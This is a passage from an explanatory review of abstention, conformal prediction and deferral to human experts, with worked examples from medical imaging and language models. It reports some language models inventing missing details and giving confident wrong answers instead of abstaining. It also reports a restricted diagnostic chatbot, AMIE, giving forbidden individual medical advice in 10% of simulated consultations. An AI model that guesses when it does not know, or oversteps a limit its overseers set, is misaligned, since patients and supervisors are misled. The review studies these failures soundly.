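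The comparison leaves out the abnormal scans that the system no longer flags. With the single threshold, 45% of flags were false alarms, which implies about 285 correct flags. With conformal triage, 5% were false alarms, which implies only about 150 correct flags. Many of the abnormal scans that are no longer flagged are presumably in the uncertain group, where a person still has to find them. A negative predictive value of 95% also means that one in twenty low-risk scans can be abnormal. That error rate might be acceptable for ordering a queue, but it is hardly acceptable for deciding whom to send home.

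Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that also gives separate guarantees to separate groups. StratCP first selects patients whose predicted diagnosis is reliable enough to act on, keeping the expected share of wrong diagnoses among them below a limit such as 5%. Every other patient gets a set of possible diagnoses to guide further tests or an expert's review. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP calibrates their sets using only calibration cases that it would also have left undecided.

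One test was to predict from a microscope slide whether a brain tumour had a mutation in an IDH gene, which doctors normally check with a molecular test. With the limit set at 5%, 4.6% of the tumours that StratCP called mutated were not, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. In another test, with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients for action, an average of 119.2 compared with 97.5. Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, estimate that using StratCP could save $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time per case for one common type of brain tumour. They list prospective trials as future work, so it is not yet known whether a hospital would achieve these savings.

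### What an average guarantee can miss

Ordinary conformal prediction gives little protection against clearing someone who is ill. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short calculation.

Write π for the prevalence and C for the share of ill people whose set includes the label "ill". Overall coverage is π × C plus (1 − π) times the coverage of healthy people. The coverage of healthy people cannot be higher than 1, so an overall coverage of at least 1 − α guarantees only that

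πC + (1 − π) ≥ 1 − α, and therefore C ≥ 1 − α/π.

When α is larger than π, the right-hand side is negative and the guarantee is vacuous. The lower bound on C is therefore max(0, 1 − α/π).

If α is 0.10 and π is 0.228, then among 1,000 people, 228 are ill and the system may leave out the true label for 100. If all 100 are ill, only 128 of the 228 ill people (56%) have "ill" in their set. If α is 0.05 and π is 0.01, only 10 of the 1,000 people are ill and the system may leave out the true label for 50, so it could miss every ill person and still have 95% coverage.

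Li and colleagues tested this on an actual model that predicted whether patients with lung cancer would die within two years. They had trained it on a group in which 59.8% of patients died in that time, and they applied it to 123 other patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died. The system released a patient without review if the set contained only "survives", and sent everyone else to a person. The researchers adjusted the model's risk scores to match the second group's lower death rate. They repeated the audit with 200 random divisions of the patients, always using separate patients to adjust the scores, calibrate the sets and measure the results.

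The adjustment cut the share of patients whom people had to review from 100% to 42.5%, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. These two figures don't show that the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Coverage for these patients was 61%, not far above the guaranteed 56%. With or without the adjustment, a second model, which used features of the tumour images, released about 41% of the patients who died, so the adjustment was not to blame in that case.

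Calibrating each class separately gives a guarantee that holds for ill people as a group. The designers set the threshold for the label "ill" using only the ill people in the calibration data, so the permitted misses can no longer all fall on this group. This requires at least 1/α − 1 ill people, which is 9 when α is 0.10 and 99 when α is 0.01. With fewer, the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list, and the method must include "ill" in every set, so it can't release anyone. At the 0.5% prevalence typical of European breast screening, finding 99 ill people would take about 20,000 examinations.

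The calibration groups in the lung-cancer audit had 31 patients each, with about seven deaths on average, and 77% of the groups had fewer than nine. With separate calibration, the system released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but people had to review 95.6% of all patients. Li and colleagues also tried calibration groups of 61, nearly all of which had enough deaths, and people still had to review 85% of patients. The model was not very good at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, so a better one would probably allow more releases. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 28 deaths, and they varied widely between random divisions of the data. The floor of 1 − α/π is a mathematical result, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

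### Changed populations

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A hospital breaks this assumption if it calibrates a system on last year's patients and then uses it at a new clinic for a different group.

Zhou and Wang measured how much this matters using six simulated groups that differed in how common errors were and how easy they were to spot. They set a 10% limit on the error rate and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding it. The exact method never exceeded the limit in 100 trials when the calibration and test data were both mixtures of all six groups, but it did in 27 of 100 when they calibrated it on three groups and tested it on the other three.

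Most of the failures on real data came from a few difficult groups. One model detected AI-generated images, and the researchers tested it on generators that were missing from the calibration data. With a limit of 20%, the exact method never failed when these generators included at most one of the three hardest, and always failed when they included all three.

Zhou and Wang also tried calibrating on each known group separately and using the strictest of the resulting thresholds. In the simulation, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the share of cases answered fell from 62% to 2%. The method still gives no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data.

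Poor labels can cause a similar failure. The head-CT researchers also tested their method on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with special care, and the negative predictive value fell below its target. They had calibrated their thresholds on labels from routine radiology reports, which probably missed more abnormalities and so made the thresholds look safer than they were.

### Gaps between groups

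Abstention can also help some groups much more than others when the population stays the same. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. In one task, a model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related, and the groups were types of sentence pair. When the model abstained on half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points. In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, abstention lowered accuracy on the worst group.

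This happens because abstention removes the least confident answers, which only helps if wrong answers tend to be less confident than right ones. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the most important patients to find because they may be untreated. Raising the threshold keeps these confident errors and may also discard correct answers with low confidence.

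Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal distribution. Abstaining more raises the model's accuracy on a group if the model is right about that group more than half the time, and lowers it if the model is right less than half the time. Overall accuracy can rise even while accuracy on one group falls, so a designer who looks only at the average won't notice.

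A partial remedy is to train the model to reduce its error on the group where that error is highest. When Jones and colleagues did this, accuracy was similar across groups before abstention, and abstention improved it for every group. But this training requires group labels for the training cases, which are often missing. Conformal sets may also contain the correct answer less often for some groups than they do on average. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* warns of this in a model that assesses narrowing of the spinal canal.

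Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, developed a classifier that also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory. It checks whether the person belongs to a subgroup at risk of discrimination, then compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men. This reduced the differences between groups in error rates and rates of favourable decisions among the cases the system answered. However, when a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it instead of abstaining, so part of the improvement may come from changed answers that no person has reviewed.

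Groups can also differ in how often the system abstains. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, whose members would then get fewer automatic answers and might wait longer for a decision. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that track what pupils know. Their overall abstention rate was about 20% and varied little by gender, from 19% to 22% across girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. But it rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not count this as unfair, because the models did not abstain more often than the difficulty of the older pupils' cases warranted. Whether the extra abstentions help or hurt those pupils depends on how well a teacher would judge the same cases, which a confidence threshold does not take into account.

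## Can language models withhold an answer or keep to a narrow role?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes free text instead of picking a label, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error or even as an abstention. Suppose someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog and says only that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so a good reply could ask for the weight or explain the calculation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, even if it answers part of the question.

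One reply can also contain many claims. If a short biography makes ten claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a biography with any false claim as one error, though they accept that the number of false claims matters too.

A language model's possible outputs are also almost unlimited. Nothing in the model prevents an appointment-booking chatbot from recommending a medicine, so any firm limit has to come from outside the model.

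### Estimating confidence

There are three common ways to estimate how confident a language model is. The first uses the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This works well for multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. In longer replies, the probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, because a model can express the same fact in many ways.

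The second method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A measure called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. It needs perhaps ten answers per question, and it misses any error that the model makes every time.

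The third is to have the model state its confidence as a number. This is easy to do, but the number can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a model whose training had rewarded only correct answers. Its average stated confidence was 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong.

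### From a confidence score to a guarantee

A system can use any of these scores to decide when to answer. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, and Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, certify a score threshold on held-out questions, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for classifiers. Both methods guarantee, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%, that the error rate among answers to new questions from the same source stays within a set limit.

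Wang and colleagues tested COIN on everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions about images. On CommonsenseQA, with an error limit of 15%, it kept 85% of the correct answers from the model Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 49% for an earlier method.

The table shows the coverage that Dong and Shinnou report for four of their models on TriviaQA.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage at a 5% limit | Coverage at a 10% limit |
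|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 51.7% |

Llama makes more errors than the largest Qwen model but can answer more questions at the 5% limit, because its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better. In 34 of 100 random splits of the questions, no confidence threshold met the 5% limit for the smallest model, so its coverage of 23.8% is an average over the other 66 splits.

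The proof corrects for the number of thresholds tried, but the experiments omit this correction, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the figures in the table. This may matter most at strict limits. For one weaker model on CommonsenseQA, only 14 of 100 trials found a threshold that met the 5% limit, and the average error rate in those trials was 5.5%, so some of these thresholds had probably passed by luck.

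Both studies also treat free-text answers much like labels. A program marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, and Wang and colleagues capped trivia answers at 32 tokens. A sentence with a wrong date might pass if the rest matched. Developers can delete doubtful claims from longer replies and keep the rest, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can also remove accurate claims and leave a vague reply.

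### Abstaining without a threshold

Most people use chatbots with no calibrated threshold for abstaining, so it also matters whether a model abstains by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail. They made some of the incomplete questions by deleting the background information from ordinary maths and science problems. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right for 88% of a sample that people checked.

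Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on, even on maths problems. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

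A written instruction describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstentions. These scores are out of date, since the models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a newer result suggests that the problem lasted into 2026. The website Live in the Future published second-hand figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since replaced. The model had the highest accuracy yet on a test of knowledge, 57%, but when it didn't know the answer, it reportedly gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

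### Why models guess

Language models give wrong answers partly because of how they first learn from text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that these errors are not inevitable.

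But most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. The table compares guessing with abstaining on the harder 40.

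| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score for accuracy | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The guesser has higher accuracy, even though it makes more than eleven times as many errors. With the penalty for errors, it ranks lower. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to t = 75%. This is Chow's rule with the penalty for abstaining, d, equal to 1 − t.

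Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model can adjust to the stakes. They admit that the right penalty depends on the use, which makes it hard to choose one for a general chatbot. Choosing one should be easier for a system with a defined task, because its developers can estimate how much harm an error would do.

Their experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a safeguard. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and each model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the change. Kirichenko and colleagues' training results also fit this account, since abstention in one family of models got worse after the training stage that rewarded verifiably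 correct answers.

### Training a model to know which answers to keep

Luo and colleagues changed the reward instead of the test. Their method ranks a batch of answers by the model's stated confidence, then adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, with the largest amounts for the most confident answers. This is meant to rank right answers above wrong ones, which accurate probabilities don't guarantee. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives no way to choose which answers to withhold.

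After the training, stated confidence was 89% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones, a wider gap than before. On questions similar to the training data, the most confident tenth of answers were right 66.0% of the time, compared with 45.5% when training had rewarded correctness alone.

The researchers then tried the model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. It answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right. That is about 30 right answers out of 38, which is too few to show that its true accuracy is above 75%. A system can meet its accuracy target and still leave almost all the questions for a person to answer. This model was small, and a stronger one should be able to answer more.

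### A chatbot that takes a history but gives no advice

Abstention can also cover a whole type of answer, however confident the model is. Google's AMIE is an experimental chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a restricted version that must leave all individual medical advice to a supervising doctor. It must not diagnose the patient or recommend treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes.

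One part of the system talks with the patient. It takes their history, forms a private list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. Its instructions forbid advice, but the researchers considered instructions alone "an insufficient safeguard", because patients often press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second language model therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it and revises any that contains advice, up to three times.

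Afterwards, a third part writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The supervising doctor reads the note and the transcript, edits the text, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the chatbot in 60 simulated text consultations with actors, whose scripts included questions about their diagnosis. Two groups of clinicians handled the same cases under the same restriction. Independent doctors found that the chatbot gave individual advice in 10% of its consultations, usually only once per consultation. The rate was 8.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 28.3% for early-career doctors. Because the chatbot had only 60 consultations, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The rate might also be higher among users determined to get a diagnosis.

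The chatbot did its permitted work well. It asked about more of the important warning symptoms than either group of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases according to an automated rating, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians because they don't normally work under such a restriction.

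Supervising the chatbot took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study, but it was a weaker safeguard than one would expect from the design. The supervising doctors' edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of the chatbot's cases and improved them in only 6.7%. Independent doctors approved of the supervisors' final decisions in only half of the chatbot's cases.

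### Instructed and enforced limits

AMIE's ban on advice is an instruction, backed by a second model that can also make mistakes. In the earlier harm formula, P(o, s) is therefore small for a forbidden output, but not zero. The worst case still includes anything the model might write, so the ceiling on harm doesn't apply.

Software can prevent a language model from producing any output outside a required format. One technique is constrained decoding, in which a program removes every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. If the only permitted outputs are "urgent", "routine" and "no answer", the model can't produce anything else, however a user phrases the request. It then works as a classifier, so developers can count its errors and set thresholds as they would for any other.

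Restricting a model's possible outputs controls their form but not whether they are true. A model with three permitted answers can still call an emergency "routine". AMIE's note writer uses constrained decoding to produce the standard sections of a medical note, but the text within each section is unrestricted, and supervising doctors sometimes had to remove invented details.

A closed list would also prevent AMIE from doing much of its job, since a good medical interview depends on follow-up questions that nobody can list in advance. Designers could restrict it to questions that doctors have approved, but the resulting history would be less thorough. They can also leave the conversation open and limit what happens afterward. AMIE's proposed diagnosis and plan go to the patient only after a doctor approves them. Similarly, a chatbot with no connection to a prescribing system can't issue a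 prescription, but a patient may still act on advice it wasn't supposed to give in the conversation.

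## When should a system hand a case to a person?

A confidence threshold picks out the cases on which a model is likely to be wrong. Handing those cases to a person reduces errors only if the person is more likely to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising a form that lacks the usual dark pigment. If the doctor who takes over is even worse at recognising this form, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The model should also hand over cases of another diagnosis if the doctor is excellent at it, even when the model's confidence is fairly high.

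### The best rule

Learning to defer means training the rule that decides which cases go to a person, using data on how well that person does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the goal as the lowest average loss for the model and the person together. Write r(x) = 1 if the system defers case x and r(x) = 0 if it answers. The average loss is then

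L = E[(1 − r(x)) × model's loss on x + r(x) × person's loss on x].

The person's loss can include a cost c for taking up their time. If every wrong answer costs 1, the best rule is to defer when

P(person is right on x) − c ≥ P(model's best answer is right on x).

Chow's rule for abstention is a special case. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to learning to abstain when the person's loss is the same on every case. For example, if the person is never wrong, c is equivalent to Chow's penalty d.

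Suppose a hospital has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. The model is right on 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones. The person is right on 95% and 85%.

| Who decides | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 784 | 140 | 92.4% |
| Person alone | 760 | 170 | 93.0% |
| Model on easy cases, person on hard ones | 784 | 170 | 95.4% |
| The same, but the person falls to 75% on hard cases | 784 | 150 | 93.4% |

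Deferral raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the person alone, and the person reads only a fifth of the cases. But the gain depends on how accurately the person reads those 200 cases. In the last row, their accuracy falls to 75%, perhaps because reading only hard cases all day is tiring, and the gain shrinks to 0.4 points. If their accuracy fell below 73%, the hospital would do better to have the person read every case.

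"Hard" here means hard for the model. Suppose 50 of the 200 hard cases are a rare type that the person gets right only 55% of the time, while the person gets 95% of the other 150 right. The person's average on hard cases is still 85%. Leaving the 50 rare cases to the model would raise overall accuracy from 95.4% to about 96.2% and give the person less work. A confidence threshold can't separate the two types if the model's confidence is 70% on both.

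The same reasoning applies to fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a judge is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases to the judge less often. In their tests, which used partly simulated decisions, learning to defer made the whole system more accurate and less biased.

### Training the model and the rule together

Developers need to train the model with a smoother loss that leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of errors. They can't use the error count itself because a tiny adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged, which doesn't show which adjustments would reduce errors. Madras and colleagues have the model produce two probabilities for each case, one for the label and one for deferring to a person. Their loss adds the model's loss, weighted by the probability of not deferring, to the person's loss, weighted by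 the probability of deferring. Training adjusts both outputs while treating the person's behavior as fixed.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. For each training case, their loss function rewards the model for putting weight on the true label and, if the person got that case right, on "defer" as well. They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises it follows the best rule for choosing a label or deferring.

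In the example above, with two possible labels and no penalty for asking a person, the ideal weights on a hard case are 38% for the more likely label, 16% for the other and 46% for "defer", so the system defers. On an easy case, the more likely label gets 50.3% and "defer" gets 48.7%, so the system answers.

Training a model jointly with the rule for deferring to a person helps most when the model is too simple to do well on everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups and a person who is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained by itself has to fit both groups and may fit neither well. Joint training lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

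However, such a model may be very poor at the cases it normally defers, which matters if the person is away and the model has to answer everything. Madras and colleagues mention limiting this by preventing the deferral decision from influencing how the model learns to predict.

### Adding a rule to a finished model

A hospital that buys an AI product usually can't retrain it, but it can add a deferral rule if it has records of what people decided on the same cases and what the right answers were. The simplest option is to set two thresholds on the model's score, as for abstention, but choose them so that the model and the person together make the fewest errors.

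Another option is to train a second model to estimate the probability that the human expert will be right, and defer when it is higher than the first model's confidence. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) instead adjusts the label probabilities to account for the expert's losses, then applies a version of Chow's rule, so that the system defers when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

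These methods work only if the person's errors follow a pattern. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models that pass cases to other models. It notes that a learned rule may do no better than a confidence threshold when the second model's outputs are hard to predict. The same should be true when cases go to a person whose mistakes look random.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral rule of this kind that Google researchers built for medical images. They trained it on three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score. It typically accepts the AI's answer at very low and very high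 scores and defers to the clinicians in between. Because the training data may include few patients with the disease, CoDoC smooths these estimates so that a handful of cases can't determine the rule.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. CoDoC either accepted the AI's answer or sent the case through the usual process of two readers and arbitration. CoDoC reduced false positives by a reported 25% compared with using that process for everyone, with no loss of sensitivity. The specificities in the study, 96.1% for the usual process and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction closer to 20%. Clinicians' workload fell by 66%, from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7.

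Dvijotham and colleagues also tried deferring to a single reader, which required only 0.15 human readings per case. Specificity was slightly higher than with double reading, at 96.5%, but sensitivity fell from 67.6% to 64.4%, so about 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed. They still describe the result as more accurate than double reading. In their statistical tests, they treated a result as no worse if it was reliably within five percentage points, which is a generous margin for a cancer screening programme.

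On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis products but not the two most accurate ones. The researchers then gave CoDoC's deferral rule an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it barely did better than those two products used alone, so no rule that used only their scores could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

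All this evidence is retrospective. The clinicians had made their decisions years earlier, during ordinary work, without seeing CoDoC's output or knowing that a system had deferred a case to them. Knowing that a case was deferred can change how people judge it. The results therefore depend on the assumption that clinicians would do as well on a stream of deferred cases as they did on the same cases in the usual mix. In the earlier table, this means assuming 85% rather than 75%.

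Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, called the CoDoC research "purely theoretical" and said they were working with outside partners to evaluate it further. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a related approach in which the AI decided the cases it was most certain about and a radiologist decided the rest. Several of them worked at Vara, whose rule-out product is now on the market with European certification. That certification is not evidence for CoDoC, which decides who handles a case by comparing the AI with the clinicians.

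### Why two good confidence scores are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no shortcut such as following whichever is more confident, the person or the model, is safe in every setting, so a hospital can't always use one instead of collecting joint records. They assume a yes-or-no question, a goal of making as few errors as possible, and two or more "agents" (people or models) whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of "yes" are "yes". A fixed rule picks an answer using only these probabilities.

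Under these assumptions, any rule guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst agent must essentially always follow the same agent. It may switch to another agent only when that agent is completely certain (95% confidence is not enough), because a calibrated agent who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong.

For example, suppose the true answer is "yes" for half the cases in each row of the table and "no" for the other half.

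| Cases | Person | Model | Following the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right, 80% confident | Right, 80% confident | Right |
| 15 | Wrong, 80% confident | Right, 60% confident | Wrong |
| 15 | Right, 60% confident | Wrong, 80% confident | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong, 60% confident | Wrong, 60% confident | Wrong |

The person and the model are both calibrated. Each is right on 60 of 75 cases at 80% confidence and on 15 of 25 cases at 60% confidence. Each is therefore right on 75 of the 100 cases, but following whichever is more confident gives only 60 right answers, because the confidence scores are accurate on average but misleading on the cases where the two disagree.

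The theorem does not rule out successful collaboration. Following the more confident agent may work well in many hospitals, but a hospital can't tell from calibration alone whether it is one of them. The theorem doesn't apply to rules learned from records that pair both agents' predictions with the true outcomes. In the example, such records would show that the less confident agent is always right when the two disagree, and a rule based on this would get 90 cases right. CoDoC and the methods of Madras and of Mozannar and Sontag all use such records. The rules they learn hold only while the person and the model keep making the same kinds of errors.

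### Limited time

The best rule so far treats the cost of asking a person as fixed, but each deferred case also delays the ones behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that passes questions to a queue of experts. They showed that the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of deferring now ÷ cost of an error),

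where the cost of deferring includes the extra waiting it causes later. Suppose an error costs 100 points and deferring costs 10 when the queue is short but 30 when it is long. The threshold is then 90% on a quiet morning and 70% on a busy afternoon. A question that the model has an 80% chance of getting right goes to an expert in the morning and gets the model's answer in the afternoon. This minimises total cost, but a hospital would have to decide whether it is acceptable for a patient's chance of seeing a doctor to depend on the time of day.

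Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system learns only from deferred questions, because nobody checks the model's answers when the system accepts them. If the system starts with too high an estimate of the model's accuracy, it stops deferring and gets no data to correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate until it has collected enough expert answers. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up and none when they answered each question before the next arrived. The study assumes that experts are always right, so it offers little evidence on whether a long queue makes them careless.

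### Changing skill

People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method lets a person's chance of being right vary with the time and with how they did on recent deferred cases, instead of treating it as fixed.

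They tested it on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy was modeled on real annotators' records. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system's overall accuracy rose from 90.4% with ordinary deferral to about 93.8%. For the other two annotators, the gains were about one and two points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but there were only 200 answers from each, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changes during the day. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

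Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, but they exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so those gains are a poor guide to what a hospital would see. One drawback of the method is that, as the person tires and the model decides more cases alone, the system may defer too rarely to detect when the person has recovered.

A person can also be consistently wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster, in this case a weather model, that tracks daily changes well but always predicts too high a temperature. An ordinary deferral system would use the forecaster's answers unchanged and soon stop consulting it. The paper's system learns how to correct the answers as well as when to ask for them, and on four sets of test data it had lower costs than seven methods that used answers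 unchanged.

This works for numerical predictions when the true value becomes known each time. Applying it to a doctor would be harder, because many diagnoses take months to confirm, and a doctor who learned of the correction might compensate for it. The doctor would also no longer make the final decision, which removes one common reason for deferring.

Giving the person better information may be an easier remedy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and what that expert sees, since the same extra test result may help one expert correct a mistake but add little for another.

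### Measuring what deferral adds

An overall accuracy of 95.4% doesn't show whether deferring helped, because the model might have done just as well on the deferred cases. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) therefore ask what would have happened to the same cases without deferral.

If the model also answers the deferred cases, evaluators can compare its answers directly with the person's. In the earlier example, the person was right on 85% of the deferred cases and the model would have been right on 70%, so deferral added 15 percentage points on those cases. If the person's accuracy fell to 75%, deferral would add only 5. Running the model in the background on deferred cases usually takes very little extra computation.

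If evaluators can't get these answers, for example because the system's owner won't disclose them, they can compare cases just on either side of the deferral threshold, which should be nearly alike except for who decided them. If the model is right on 80% of the cases that narrowly miss deferral and the person is right on 88% of those that narrowly qualify, deferral raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points at the threshold, and deferring slightly more cases would probably help. This method can't estimate the effect of deferral on cases far from the threshold, which may include the hardest ones.

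Both comparisons assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Queues and fatigue break this assumption. A hospital could deal with this by switching the system on for randomly chosen weeks and off for the others, then comparing all the results.

### What must be assured

When a system defers cases to a person, assurance has to cover the person as well as the model. The person's usual accuracy, 93.0% in the example, is a poor guide because it comes mostly from easy cases that they will no longer see. The hospital needs their accuracy on the deferred cases, measured while they work with the system. If a person gets 170 of 200 deferred cases right, their true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. That is enough to show that deferral beats having the person read everything, since in the example they needed to get at least 73% of deferred cases right.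 Measuring each reader separately, or mornings and afternoons separately, with the same precision would take about 200 deferred cases for each.

The hospital also has to show that people can handle the deferrals on its busiest days, and decide what happens to the overflow. If the person has time for only 100 of the 200 hard cases and the model decides the rest, accuracy in the example falls from 95.4% to 93.9%. Choosing those 100 from the 150 on which the person does best would raise it to 94.9%, but only if the rule can separate those 150 from the other 50.

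The model's accuracy can change after launch, and so can the person's accuracy and capacity. Deferred cases don't show how often the model is wrong on the cases it answers alone, so people also have to check a random sample of those. In a sample of 200, a fall in the model's accuracy from 98% to 95% would mean about 10 errors instead of 4. The hospital has to include the time for these checks when it estimates how many deferred cases its staff can handle.

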